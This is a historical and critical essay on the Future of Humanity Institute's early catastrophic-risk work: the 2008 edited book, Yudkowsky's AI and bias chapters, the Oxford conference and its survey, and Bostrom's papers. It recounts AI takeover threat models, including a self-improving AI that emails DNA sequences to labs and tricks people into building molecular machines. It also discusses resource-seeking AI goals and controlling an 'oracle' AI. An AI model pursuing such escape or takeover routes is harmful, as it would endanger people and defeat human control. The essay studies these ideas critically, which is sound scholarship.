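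The reaction was that slow only because some neutrons emerge several seconds late. These brought the average time between generations to about a tenth of a second, so two minutes contained some 1,200 generations, and 1.0006 multiplied by itself 1,200 times is about 2. If the reaction had not needed the late neutrons, Yudkowsky wrote, its intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. He concluded that research on a process can be slow even if the process itself is fast. He also concluded that a program in which each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more is very different from one in which it leads to 1.0006, although its builders might hardly notice the change from one to the other.

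All these figures describe neutrons. Nobody had measured a *k* for self-improving programs, and it could stay below 1, or fall back below it as the easy improvements ran out. Yudkowsky called the reactor only loosely analogous and conceded that he could not make a precise calculation. He also drew an analogy to human evolution, in which a brain about three times the size of a chimpanzee's took humans from caves to skyscrapers. He thought sharp jumps were the most likely outcome, but his advice did not rest only on this forecast. He argued that a design that stays safe through a sudden jump should also be safe if progress is slow, whereas a design that relies on slow progress fails if the jump comes.

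He also tried to show how a machine without hands could affect the world. It might work out how proteins fold, email DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and pay or trick someone into mixing the results. The mixture would form a primitive molecular machine that could build better ones. He guessed this would take about a week, and stressed that it was only a scenario he had thought of. An AI with such tools "neither hates you, nor loves you", he wrote, but it could use your atoms for something else.

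He therefore argued that work on Friendly AI should start early, though people often told him that nobody needed to worry about it before AI existed. He answered that people had rarely had clear warning of past technological revolutions, that the mathematics would take years, and that a solution found after the machine was running would come too late. He thought cheaper computing made the problem worse because it let people build an AI by brute force, with less understanding, but didn't help them make it friendly. If the first powerful AI could prevent or defeat all later ones, its builders had to get it right on the first attempt.

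This led Yudkowsky to prefer what he called local strategies, in which a small group with enough talent and money solves a specific problem. He wrote that raising $100 million would be hard, but far easier than pushing through a global political change. He doubted that limits on supercomputers would do much good, since laptops eventually become as powerful as earlier supercomputers. His preference for local strategies fits his argument, and it also favors the kind of work his employer was trying to do.

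### The chapter on biases

In his other chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky surveyed existing research on about ten errors that psychologists have reproduced in experiments, including overconfidence, hindsight bias, and the tendency of bystanders to leave action to someone else.

Several of these biases bear on disasters that have never happened. People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky (2008) cited a study which found that when people misjudged how common a cause of death was, their errors closely followed how often two newspapers reported it. He also cited research on people living on flood plains who refuse even heavily subsidised insurance, apparently because they cannot imagine a flood worse than those they remember. He noted that the largest catastrophes in recorded history had killed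 tens of millions of people, and that much larger figures, above all extinction, seem to put people into "a different mode of thinking". He wrote that people who would never hurt a child may say that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive.

The psychology chapter prepares readers for the AI chapter. Yudkowsky (2006), circulating drafts in *Two draft papers*, advised anyone who planned to read both to start with the psychology. Readers who do so learn first that a lack of precedent makes a danger feel smaller than it may be. The psychology was respectable, much of it drawn from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and readers could accept it without holding any view about machines. The chapter also let Yudkowsky, who had no academic credentials, show that he could summarise an established literature accurately.

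Yudkowsky also gave readers a reason to distrust him. He described the conjunction fallacy, in which adding detail to a story often makes people think it more probable, although it becomes less probable because more has to go right. His email-and-proteins scenario is a detailed story of this kind, and he warned of the fallacy shortly before telling it. Doubting one's reasons for dismissing a risk does not show that the risk is large, and for that readers have only the arguments in the AI chapter.

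### What checking the chapters had

There is less evidence of peer review than one would expect for a book from Oxford University Press. The FHI's page for the book quotes *Nature* calling it "a mine of peer-reviewed information". The press probably consulted the usual outside readers, but Bostrom and Ćirković name no referees. They thank one person, the physicist Cosma Shalizi, for a critical reading of an entire draft, and they also thank three members of the press's staff. The book does not show whether an AI specialist assessed Yudkowsky's chapter for the press.

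He sought some criticism himself. In June 2006 he sent links to both drafts to several mailing lists, including the Extropian list and those of the World Transhumanist Association and his own institute. He said he might not have much time for further editing but could still correct "gross mistakes". These readers knew the subject, and most probably shared his concerns. At least one opponent, Hibbard, saw a draft before publication and got a reply in print.

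The AI chapter changed in those months. The June 2006 draft was titled *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*. The published title adds "positive and negative factor", and Yudkowsky explained in the text that underestimating intelligence means underestimating its possible benefits as well as its harms. It is unclear whether he or the editors wanted the change.

### Reviews and citations

Seth Baum, a risk scholar then in the geography department at Pennsylvania State University, reviewed the book chapter by chapter for the journal *Risk Analysis*. He gave the AI chapter one sentence, which said that AI is "very difficult to assess" but might eventually destroy humanity or, if friendly, protect it from every other global catastrophe. He did not discuss the reactor, the tank story or the argument about goals. Baum was glad that the editors had included AI and nanotechnology, which he called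 "exotic" risks without strong institutional research support, and thought people might ignore them at their peril. He also wrote that some chapters were clearly more authoritative than others, but did not name any. He ended by agreeing that nothing was more important than the book's subject.

The reviewer for *Disaster Prevention and Management*, a journal for disaster specialists, was more amused. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2009), a short notice, calls the book "risk assessment meets science fiction". It mentions hostile AI "run amok" once, in a list with asteroids, climate change and alien invasion. The reviewer praised Yudkowsky's other chapter as a clear overview and gave his affiliation with the Singularity Institute without comment. Hostile extraterrestrials, which occupy only one section of Ćirković's chapter, received more space in the review than AI.

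*Book review*, a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, engaged with Yudkowsky's argument most closely of the three reviews and was the only one to test a step in it. The blogger judged the AI chapter probably the most important in the book, because few people trying to build AI seemed to understand the possibilities it describes. The post called the claims about how fast an AI could take over implausible, but added that Yudkowsky's conclusion requires only a large first-mover advantage, which depends only weakly on speed.

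Over time the chapter became a standard reference. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which Wikipedia's article on friendly artificial intelligence calls the field's leading textbook, cites it for Yudkowsky's view that designers should build in friendliness from the start. Springer's later volume *Singularity Hypotheses* includes a chapter called *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, whose abstract repeats the opening of the 2008 chapter almost word for word.

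Readers could always get the same text free elsewhere. Yudkowsky put the drafts on his institute's website in 2006, and the page Yudkowsky (2007) offers the AI chapter under a licence that lets anyone copy it unaltered. The book gave the argument a date, page numbers and a publisher that a textbook writer could cite without explanation. Specialists on AI risk cared less about formal publication, and some cited his self-published work alongside the chapter.

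### Borrowed weight

A sceptic could object that the book makes AI risk seem more serious than the evidence justifies, because readers who see it in the same table of contents as asteroids and epidemics may assume that the chapters rest on similar evidence. Napier could use craters and telescope surveys to estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth, and Kilbourne had centuries of epidemics to draw on. Yudkowsky relied on analogies, and he conceded at the start of his chapter that AI has no actuarial statistics like those for asteroid strikes.

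The editors had anticipated much of this. Their introduction separates risks with hard data, such as asteroids, from those where analysis must depend on "plausibility arguments, analogies, and subjective judgement". They say that AI is not an ongoing or imminent risk, that its seriousness is more disputed than that of pandemics, and that the present risk from superintelligence is virtually zero because the technology does not exist. They also warn readers not to judge a risk's importance by the number of pages it gets. They defend including such risks because leaving out whatever cannot be measured would mean ignoring some of the largest dangers.

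The book also covered risks that its contributors judged to be small. Wilczek argues that particle accelerators pose no credible threat, and Dar found the risks from space very small. The editors included such cases deliberately, because it is useful to learn that a risk is small. Hughes's chapter has a section that treats the singularity, the expected moment when machine intelligence takes off, as a modern form of the old belief in a coming end or transformation of the world. The book as a whole therefore gave readers reasons to doubt Yudkowsky as well as reasons to believe him.

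Most people who come across the book do not read all of it. The publicity text, which the Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) reproduces, promises that 25 "leading experts" will examine the "gravest risks facing humanity", and lists general artificial intelligence with nuclear war and global warming. It includes none of the editors' caveats, and neither does a citation to "Yudkowsky (2008)". The objection is therefore a fair criticism of how the book circulated, but not of how Bostrom and Ćirković wrote it.

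The reviews suggest that the AI chapter gained only limited credibility from the chapters around it. Baum took it seriously without examining its reasoning, as the sceptic fears, but he was already sympathetic. The reviewer in *Disaster Prevention and Management* thought the speculative chapters made the book sound like science fiction, despite its sober accounts of nuclear terrorism and climate change.

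## The 2008 conference, its survey and the policy workshop

FHI held a conference with the same name as the book at Oxford's Saïd Business School from 17 to 20 July 2008, two weeks after the date it gives for the book's publication. On the conference website, FHI said the aim was to "advance knowledge and increase academic interest in this neglected area". Hughes (2008), in *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford*, described it as a way to bring together some of the book's contributors. Sixteen of the 25 listed speakers had written chapters. The other nine included a CERN physicist, a NASA scientist and the president of the Society for Risk Analysis.

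The fullest account of the meeting comes from Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the American magazine Reason. He disclosed that FHI had paid his travel expenses and said it had put no conditions on his reporting. In *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* he described a "small, and rather dapper audience" and called the keynote speaker, Sir Crispin Tickell, "mostly an old-fashioned Green catastrophist". Tickell was a retired British diplomat who ran the Policy Foresight Programme at the James Martin Institute, a co-sponsor of the conference. He worried about overpopulation, land degradation, fresh water, climate change, fossil fuels and the loss of species, and later added dangerous new technologies. The book launch followed the lecture, with wine in the school's entrance hall.

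The lectures followed roughly the same divisions as the book. The Future of Humanity Institute's provisional programme lists them as follows.

| Day | Theme | Speakers and subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 18 July | Contexts | Jonathan Wiener (rare disasters and government); Eliezer Yudkowsky (thinking rationally about the end of the world); Michelangelo Mangano (particle physics); James Hughes (millennial thinking); Peter Taylor (insurance); Christopher Wills (ecological diversity); Robin Hanson (social collapse) |
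| Saturday 19 July | Nature | David Morrison (cosmic impacts); Arnon Dar (exploding stars and other cosmic threats); William Napier (comets and asteroids); Fred Adams (the far future of the universe); John Oxford (the 1918 influenza); Ali Nouri (biotechnology) |
| Saturday 19 July | Hostile acts | Joseph Cirincione (nuclear war); William Potter and Gary Ackerman (nuclear terrorism) |
| Sunday 20 July | Unintended consequences, after a first talk by Steve Rayner on culture and catastrophe | Yudkowsky (AI); Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix (nanotechnology); Rafaela Hillerbrand, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg (estimating very small probabilities); Dave Frame (climate change) |

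### The lecture on AI

Yudkowsky gave the only lecture on AI out of the conference's twenty, and he was the only speaker with two lectures. The Future of Humanity Institute's speaker list includes eight people with the title of professor, while Yudkowsky appears without a title as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute. Nobody on the list held a post in computer science. On the Friday, he spoke between Wiener, a law professor at Duke University and president of the Society for Risk Analysis, and Mangano, a senior theoretical physicist at CERN. Each of the three had fifty minutes.

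The two lectures followed the order in which Yudkowsky had advised people to read his chapters, with psychology before AI. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), the first argued that people reached the Moon only after they stopped treating a Moon landing as a "wondrous tale" and began treating it as an engineering problem, and that they would have to think about global catastrophes in the same way. The mild abstract for the AI lecture suggested that intelligence is hard to analyse, and that people may therefore overlook it as a force for good or harm.

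The lecture was blunter, judging by Reason's *The End of Humanity*. Yudkowsky went over the main argument of his chapter, from the wide range of possible minds to the claim that people would get only one chance to build a friendly one. An AI that ran a million times faster than a brain, he said, could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He argued that it would probably want to improve itself, because a more capable version would be better at achieving whatever goals it had. If those goals were hostile to people, the machine would simply kill everyone, with no final battle and nowhere to hide.

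Yudkowsky thought that existing computers were already powerful enough to run an AI and that researchers just did not know how to write one. Bailey reports this claim without a supporting argument. Yudkowsky also said that "you cannot throw money or regulations at this problem for an easy solution", and recommended a lot of mathematical research on friendly AI. Bailey called this advice "somewhat self-serving". Hughes wondered aloud how long it would be before "Sarah Connor Brigades", named after the heroine of the *Terminator* films, began shooting AI researchers. Bailey records no technical objection from the audience.

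The lecture's effect depended partly on what the other specialists said about their own subjects. Michael Brooks of New Scientist found most of them reassuring, in a report that Sir Frederick (2008) copied to an online discussion group in *Bad News*. Potter said it was hard to think of a plausible way for terrorists to wipe out humanity with stolen nuclear material. Morrison said no asteroid like the one that ended the Cretaceous period was on its way, and Mangano dismissed fears about the Large Hadron Collider, which was about to start up. Brooks put AI and nanotechnology among the threats that "remain unquantifiable". Bailey wrote in his own report that the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism accepted that neither would end the species, while AI and nanotechnology could.

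AI therefore looked worse beside the established risks than it might have on its own. A listener could conclude that it deserved more study, or equally that it stayed near the top because it was the risk nobody yet knew how to measure, so nobody could rule it out as Mangano had ruled out a disaster at the collider.

Some of the lectures gave listeners reasons for the second reading. Rayner, who directed the James Martin Institute, was due to speak on why people find prophecies of doom believable, finishing five minutes before Yudkowsky began on AI. He argued that such prophecies typically involve a force beyond humanity that intervenes in its affairs and a moral demand that people change their ways, and that modern fears keep these features even when they are presented as scientific. His abstract does not mention machines, but a superintelligence fits the description. Frame, an Oxford climate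 researcher, told the meeting that scientists have outsized policy, publishing and funding incentives to study catastrophes over likelier but duller outcomes. FHI was an obvious example of a group with those incentives.

### The survey

Participants also received an informal questionnaire, which asked for their best guess at the chance that various disasters would happen before 2100, at three levels of severity. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), FHI's first research report, reports the answers in five pages. The table gives the median answers, so half of the respondents gave a higher figure and half a lower one.

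| Risk before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
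| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any cause | – | – | 19% |

Respondents ranked superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons as the joint most likely causes of extinction, although they thought both far less likely than war or disease to kill a million people. AI is the only risk listed with the same median estimate for a billion deaths as for extinction. For wars, the estimate falls from 30 per cent to 4 per cent. People who accept Yudkowsky's view that a hostile superintelligence would leave no survivors would probably answer this way, although we cannot tell from medians how any one person reasoned.

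These figures record opinion at one meeting and cannot serve as forecasts. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted each answer as a grey dot but did not say how many people answered or who they were. The respondents had chosen to attend a four-day conference on global catastrophe, run by an institute that studied it, and probably included some of the speakers. No speaker, as far as the list shows, worked in academic AI research. It is also unclear whether people filled in the form before or after Yudkowsky's lecture.

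Blank answers are another problem. Sandberg and Bostrom left them out, but noted that some might have meant a probability of zero. Suppose, for illustration, that 25 people returned the form and ten of them left the AI question blank because they thought the idea absurd. Counting those ten as zeros would move the median from the eighth-lowest of the other 15 answers to the third-lowest. The effect would be strongest for the most speculative risks, which more people are likely to have skipped.

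Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They named several likely distortions, including the availability heuristic, which makes easily imagined events seem more probable, and unpacking bias, which leads people to give a higher total when a question splits a danger into parts. On 24 July, four days after the conference ended, Sandberg wrote in a blog post about it, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), that asking people to estimate likelihoods invites "cognitive biases, politics and mixing up probability with concern". He added that practically all the disagreements at the meeting had been about probability of some kind.

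The Spectator's review of Ough's book compared estimating the probabilities of one-off catastrophes with "a game of blindfold darts", because nobody agrees on how to calculate them. That criticism is too strong for asteroids, which astronomers can count, but it is fair for the survey's AI figure.

The report on the *Global catastrophic risks survey* had modest formal standing. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* describes its technical reports as too brief, too technical or too far from mainstream interest for a journal. Oxford's online archive labels the survey "Reviewed (other)", a vaguer term than the "Peer reviewed" it gives Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks.

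People quoted the survey anyway. Bostrom had given his superintelligence scenario no probability in 2002, and now there was a number from Oxford. In a 2013 article in the journal *Global Policy*, he cited the 19 per cent as the result of an informal poll of mainly academic experts, and warned that their views might not represent those of experts in general. His description was accurate, but the word "experts" can mislead. Someone who knows a great deal about comets or enriched uranium has no special knowledge of superintelligent machines, and the headline figure combines guesses about all of them.

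### The policy workshop

On Monday 21 July, FHI and Tickell's Policy Foresight Programme held a workshop at the James Martin 21st Century School. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell 2008) lists 28 participants, 16 of whom had been on the conference's list of speakers. The participants included James Martin, the School's director Ian Goldin, the Oxford economist Paul Klemperer and a director of an investment firm. Two came from the British government. John Tesh was a deputy director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the part of the Cabinet Office that prepares for emergencies, and Dan Hamza-Goodacre worked on adaptation to climate change at the environment department. Yudkowsky attended but did not give a talk.

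The workshop agreed six main recommendations to government. One was to promote an international process for assessing catastrophic risks from new biotechnologies that could help people make weapons, and for identifying regulations to reduce those risks. Others concerned highly enriched uranium, several disasters striking at once, a stable market for investment in adapting to catastrophe, and better forecasting methods. Another called for more research on the most severe catastrophes that could happen in 10 to 50 years. That research could include AI, but none of the six recommendations mentions it. The record of the talks and discussion mentions AI only once, when Bostrom lists the subjects of the book.

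Bostrom's own talk covered biological and nuclear dangers, food stockpiles, and the harm governments do when they overreact. He was not necessarily hiding his interest in AI from the officials. He had told Patterson (2008), in *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, that nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and pandemics ranked high among near- and medium-term dangers, and had described superintelligent machines as a risk from future technology.

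Officials could also act on biotechnology. Machines that copy and assemble DNA already existed, and Nouri had pointed out at the conference that automation and centralisation in the industry created opportunities for checks. Brooks gave the example that US authorities would hear of anyone who tried to order the Ebola virus without a licence. AI had no comparable checkpoint. Its main advocate had just said that regulation offered no easy solution, and survey respondents disagreed about whether governments should avoid funding such technologies or start crash programmes to get them into the right hands.

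The National Risk Register, due out that August, covered the risks likely to arise in the next five years, and this short horizon was a further obstacle. Tesh said about 100 people around government had helped to identify and rank the risks. One participant objected that some of the greatest risks might not arrive for 15 years or more, yet countries needed to start preparing now. Tesh replied that his office was not limited to short-term risks, and that a five-year assessment caught most of the common ones. A danger that Bostrom and Ćirković themselves had called virtually zero for the present had little chance of getting on to the register.

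### How the press described the speakers

Much of the press coverage emphasised the speakers' academic standing. CNN's preview, which a blogger reposted as *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* (2008), announced "a group of experts from around the world" and identified Bostrom as director of Oxford's FHI. It quoted his warning that a mistake with superintelligent machines could mean human extinction. But it also called him a leading thinker of transhumanism, and spent most of its length on the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was not on the programme, and his prediction that people would merge with machines. The blogger put "experts" in inverted commas and doubted that anyone could be an expert on the subject.

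*Bostrom and H+ profiled in CNN* (2008), published by Hughes's organisation, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), called the preview "extraordinarily warm" and introduced Bostrom as IEET's chair. H+ is the usual abbreviation for transhumanism. Three years after FHI's founding, reporters could still describe its director as both an Oxford academic and a transhumanist in the same article.

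Coverage after the event was more conventional. Brooks wrote that physicists, sociologists, microbiologists and philosophers had contributed, and he named the university or laboratory of most of the people he quoted. Bostrom told him that the biggest questions had until then been left to "speculation by journalists and retired physicists", and that gathering academic researchers made it possible to compare the risks. Brooks placed Yudkowsky, who had presented the risk from AI, at the Singularity Institute in Palo Alto, but did not discuss the fact that he was not an academic researcher in the usual sense.

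Times Higher Education, the trade paper of British universities, also reported the conference. *University of Oxford* (2008) identified FHI as part of the philosophy faculty, the credential that mattered to the paper's readers. It quoted Bostrom on the need to "seek understanding and take the most cost-effective steps to make the world safer", language that an economist or a civil engineer could also have used.

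### Contacts, recordings and a mixed audience

The book had put Yudkowsky's argument beside chapters on nuclear war and asteroids, but the contributors who wrote those chapters did not need to read it. At the conference, attendees who stayed until Sunday could hear him present it and ask him questions. The Singularity Institute could already draw a far larger crowd. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, counted about 600 people at its San Francisco summit, but they had come to hear about superintelligent machines, while the Oxford audience included nuclear and asteroid specialists who had come for other reasons. FHI did not begin holding its own conferences on AI until 2011.

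Hughes describes evenings in the Eagle and Child pub and a punting trip on which Bostrom was so competitive that he nearly tipped his guests into the river. Some of the contacts lasted beyond the week. In November the organisations that Hughes, Treder and Phoenix ran held another event on catastrophic risk, in California, with the Lifeboat Foundation. Its announcement, *Global Catastrophic Risks: Building a Resilient Civilization*, lists Potter, the nuclear specialist, with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. START, Ackerman's research consortium on terrorism, publicised his Oxford talk through Bailey's article in *The End of Humanity*. The article's full title includes "God-Like Artificial Intelligences". Neither Potter nor Ackerman seems to have minded the association with AI risk, and there is no sign that it changed either man's view of AI.

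AI was less prominent in the public record of the conference than in its programme. The Oxford Martin School's page on the conference lists about a dozen topics, including supernovae and the insurance industry, but not AI. The University of Oxford's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference 2008* (2008) has recordings of seven talks, including Bostrom's introduction, Hanson on social collapse, Hughes on millennial thinking and Adams on the death of the universe. It does not include either of Yudkowsky's lectures.

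## Publishing in philosophy and risk journals

The book and the conference brought AI risk to the attention of specialists in other dangers, but refereed articles counted for more in the philosophy faculty, and FHI's staff needed them for grants and future jobs. Journals can also print rebuttals after an argument appears, which edited books rarely do, creating a public record of objections and answers.

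### The main papers and where they appeared

Bostrom and his colleagues made most of their journal arguments about catastrophe in eight papers published from 2002 to 2013. Two of them matter most for AI risk. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that anyone who wants to do the most good should put preventing human extinction first. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and protect itself. The dates and venues below come from the Future of Humanity Institute's publications list, and the journal descriptions reflect reputation and readership, not acceptance rates.

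| Paper | Year | Venue | Kind of venue | Subject | Before FHI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Existential Risks" | 2002 | *Journal of Evolution and Technology* | Online journal of the transhumanist movement | Ways humanity could end, including superintelligence | Yes |
| "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" | 2003 | *The Philosophical Quarterly* | Selective general philosophy journal | Whether our world is a simulation | Yes |
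| "Astronomical Waste" | 2003 | *Utilitas* | Specialist journal on utilitarianism | Why safety matters more than speed | Yes |
| "Is a Doomsday Catastrophe Likely?" (with Max Tegmark) | 2005 | *Nature* | Among the most selective science journals | How often cosmic disasters happen | Barely after its founding |
| "Probing the Improbable" | 2010 | *Journal of Risk Research* | Specialist risk journal | Errors in estimates of tiny risks | No |
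| "Anthropic Shadow" | 2010 | *Risk Analysis* | Leading risk journal | Why the past understates some dangers | No |
| "The Superintelligent Will" | 2012 | *Minds and Machines* | Specialist journal on AI and philosophy | The goals of advanced AI | No |
| "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" | 2013 | *Global Policy* | Policy journal | Why governments should care about extinction | No |

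The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) marks "Existential Risks" and "Astronomical Waste" as "pre-FHI" in its list of key papers. The simulation paper also predates FHI, and *Nature* published Bostrom's paper with the physicist Tegmark in December 2005, before Sandberg had started work. Bostrom therefore produced half of the papers in the table with the support of a Yale lectureship and a British Academy fellowship, and FHI inherited the papers' reputation.

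The two most selective venues, *Nature* and *The Philosophical Quarterly*, carried papers on cosmic disasters and simulated worlds. "Existential Risks", which has a short entry on superintelligence, appeared in the transhumanists' own journal. The first paper in the table devoted to AI risk appeared in 2012, in a special issue on the theory and philosophy of AI edited by the philosopher Vincent Müller. Müller knew Bostrom and worked with FHI through the Oxford programme on future technology, which Bostrom directed. Bostrom thanks three anonymous referees, so people outside Müller's circle may well have judged the paper.

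The papers from 2005 and 2010 are about method, and a referee with the right training could check them line by line. In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom argued that, contrary to a common argument, the Earth's survival for billions of years does not show that cosmic disasters are rare, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however unusual that is. They estimated the rate from the date of the Earth's formation instead. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They calculated that such a disaster strikes a given place at most about once in a billion years.

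In "Anthropic Shadow", Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom extended the idea to dangers that leave traces in rock. If a disaster had wiped out our ancestors, we wouldn't be here to find its traces, so the geological record makes the worst disasters look rarer than they are. The editors of *Risk Analysis* named the paper the best of the year, according to the REF case study.

"Probing the Improbable" grew out of the same work as the lecture that Hillerbrand, Ord and Sandberg gave at the 2008 conference. They split the chance of a disaster into two parts:

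P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such report in 10,000 contains a serious mistake, and when a report is mistaken the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The chance that the report is mistaken and disaster happens is then one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. The three applied this to the safety studies for particle accelerators, and Sandberg writes that they found the earlier analysis somewhat flawed. The same equation applies to arguments that a danger is large. If an argument for AI risk may well be flawed, the estimate of that risk depends mostly on what a reader would believe without the argument.

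These papers helped the study of AI risk indirectly, by showing other academics that people at FHI could do careful work on events that have never happened. None of the papers mentions a hostile machine in its title or needs one for its argument.

In its case study for the REF, Oxford listed four publications on existential risk and claimed that their quality was "evidenced in each case by the place of publication". The four were the *Nature* paper, "Anthropic Shadow", the 2008 book and a chapter by Bostrom on the future of humanity. Only the book has a part devoted to AI. The places of publication were evidence that good journals and presses had accepted FHI's work, but not that its views on AI were sound.

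### How much of the early work concerned AI

FHI counted forty journal papers from November 2005 to July 2007. Sandberg also lists 32 papers in preparation, 43 other articles and book chapters, five books, and 20 reprints and translations. That was a lot for a director and a handful of researchers. Sandberg doesn't divide the forty journal papers by subject, but he writes that AI "wasn't yet a core part" of FHI's academic research in those years, although its members had long discussed the danger from AI.

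The institute's publications list has about thirty journal pieces dated 2005 to 2007 by FHI's staff and by associates such as Hanson, not counting magazine articles and repeated entries. Judging by their titles, two concern AI. "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", in the *Review of Contemporary Philosophy*, was a reprint of a 2003 essay. "Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds" is two or three pages long. If the official forty included both, AI's share was roughly 5 per cent. Counting two papers on related subjects would double it. One is "What is a Singleton?", about a world with a single decision-making agency at the top, and the other is about whether duplicating a brain would duplicate its experiences.

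The rest covered prediction markets, ageing, computer models of neurons and, above all, human enhancement. FHI's most prestigious philosophy article of this period was probably "The Reversal Test", which Bostrom and Ord published in the journal *Ethics* in 2006. They argued that people who think it would be bad either to raise or to lower some human ability, such as intelligence, should explain why the present level happens to be best. Otherwise, they may be favouring the status quo. Moral philosophers could assess this argument without forming any opinion about the future of technology.

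The count is also a weaker measure of refereeing than it seems, because some texts appeared more than once. "Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds" came out in two journals. Bostrom (2009) openly records that *The Future of Humanity* was a chapter in a Palgrave collection and was reprinted the same year in the journal *Geopolitics, History, and International Relations*. Addleton Academic Publishers lists *Astronomical Waste* among its own articles, although the paper had already come out in *Utilitas*. Reprinting helps authors reach more readers, but it adds a title to the list without showing that any new referee looked at the argument.

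The number of AI papers rose after 2010. Some of the early ones never went to a journal, such as "Utility Indifference", which Stuart Armstrong wrote in 2010 and FHI issued as a technical report. Armstrong joined as a researcher in AI safety in 2011, and FHI's list for 2012 has three substantial journal articles on advanced AI. One was "The Superintelligent Will". In another, in *Minds and Machines*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed how to control an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. In the third, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom asked whether AI must be feasible because blind evolution produced intelligence. Bostrom's work on observers, which had made his name in philosophy, was directly relevant to this question. The article warned that evolved observers would find themselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence, even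 if that was extremely rare.

### The calculation in "Astronomical Waste"

*Utilitas* publishes work on utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. Bostrom argued in the journal that the stars' energy is going to waste when it could be supporting people, so every year that humanity delays settling space, it loses lives that could have been worth living. He made two estimates of the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, one for people simulated on computers and one for people with ordinary bodies.

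| Step | Simulated people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| What one star can support | 10⁴² computer operations per second | 10¹⁰ people |
| What one person needs | 10¹⁷ operations per second | Included above |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ | 10¹³ × 10¹⁰ = 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | About 3 × 10²⁸ | About 3 × 10¹³ |

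The last row assumes lives of a century, or about three billion seconds. Bostrom rounded the simulated figure to 10²⁹ and later wrote that a second's gain would create "more than" that many lives, though his inputs give only about a third as many. The error does not affect his argument. He also mentioned an estimate by Ćirković of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but did not rely on it because it assumes that people could use all the lost energy.

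Bostrom's estimates rely on sources of varying quality. For the power of a computer built around a star, he cites an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury. For the computing power of the brain, he cites his own 1998 paper on superintelligence and a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He writes that the exact numbers don't matter because even the lowest estimate is huge.

Bostrom argued that, given these numbers, a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, because a civilisation that dies out never reaches the stars. He claimed that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He didn't show the working, but it is short. Suppose that a settled supercluster would produce value at a steady rate for *T* years. A delay of *d* years loses the fraction *d/T* of that value, while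 one extra percentage point of survival gains a hundredth of it, so the two are equal when *d* is *T*/100. Galaxies last for billions of years, and a hundredth of one billion is 10 million. If survival is uncertain anyway, the delay loses less expected value, and the case for safety is stronger. Bostrom therefore summed up the utilitarian's duty in the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

He then asked how much of this holds for people who reject total utilitarianism. On a "person-affecting" view, our duties are to people who exist now or will exist anyway, and failing to create happy people wrongs nobody. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, a total of 240 billion years. Bostrom put this loss in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, which makes preventing extinction very important but not the only priority.

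The answer changes if some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from the resources of other stars. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1 per cent. Someone who accepts this would want the technology to arrive before the present generation dies, and would have to weigh speed against safety. The firm conclusion holds for utilitarians and others who count future lives in roughly the same way.

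A referee for *Utilitas* could check nearly all of this reasoning. Bostrom states which moral views it applies to, including that they must add up well-being across people and not heavily discount the future, and he admits that he has set aside the possibility of affecting infinitely many people. He thanks the moral philosophers John Broome, Roger Crisp and James Lenman for comments, along with Hanson and Ćirković. A referee could not check whether anyone can build a computer around a star, or whether simulated people would be conscious, but the comparison between speed and safety holds even if Bostrom is wrong about either, because the number of lives cancels out. If each star could support a billion times fewer people, the trade-off would still be 10 million years. However, the claim that safety should come before feeding the hungry does depend on the number of lives being huge.

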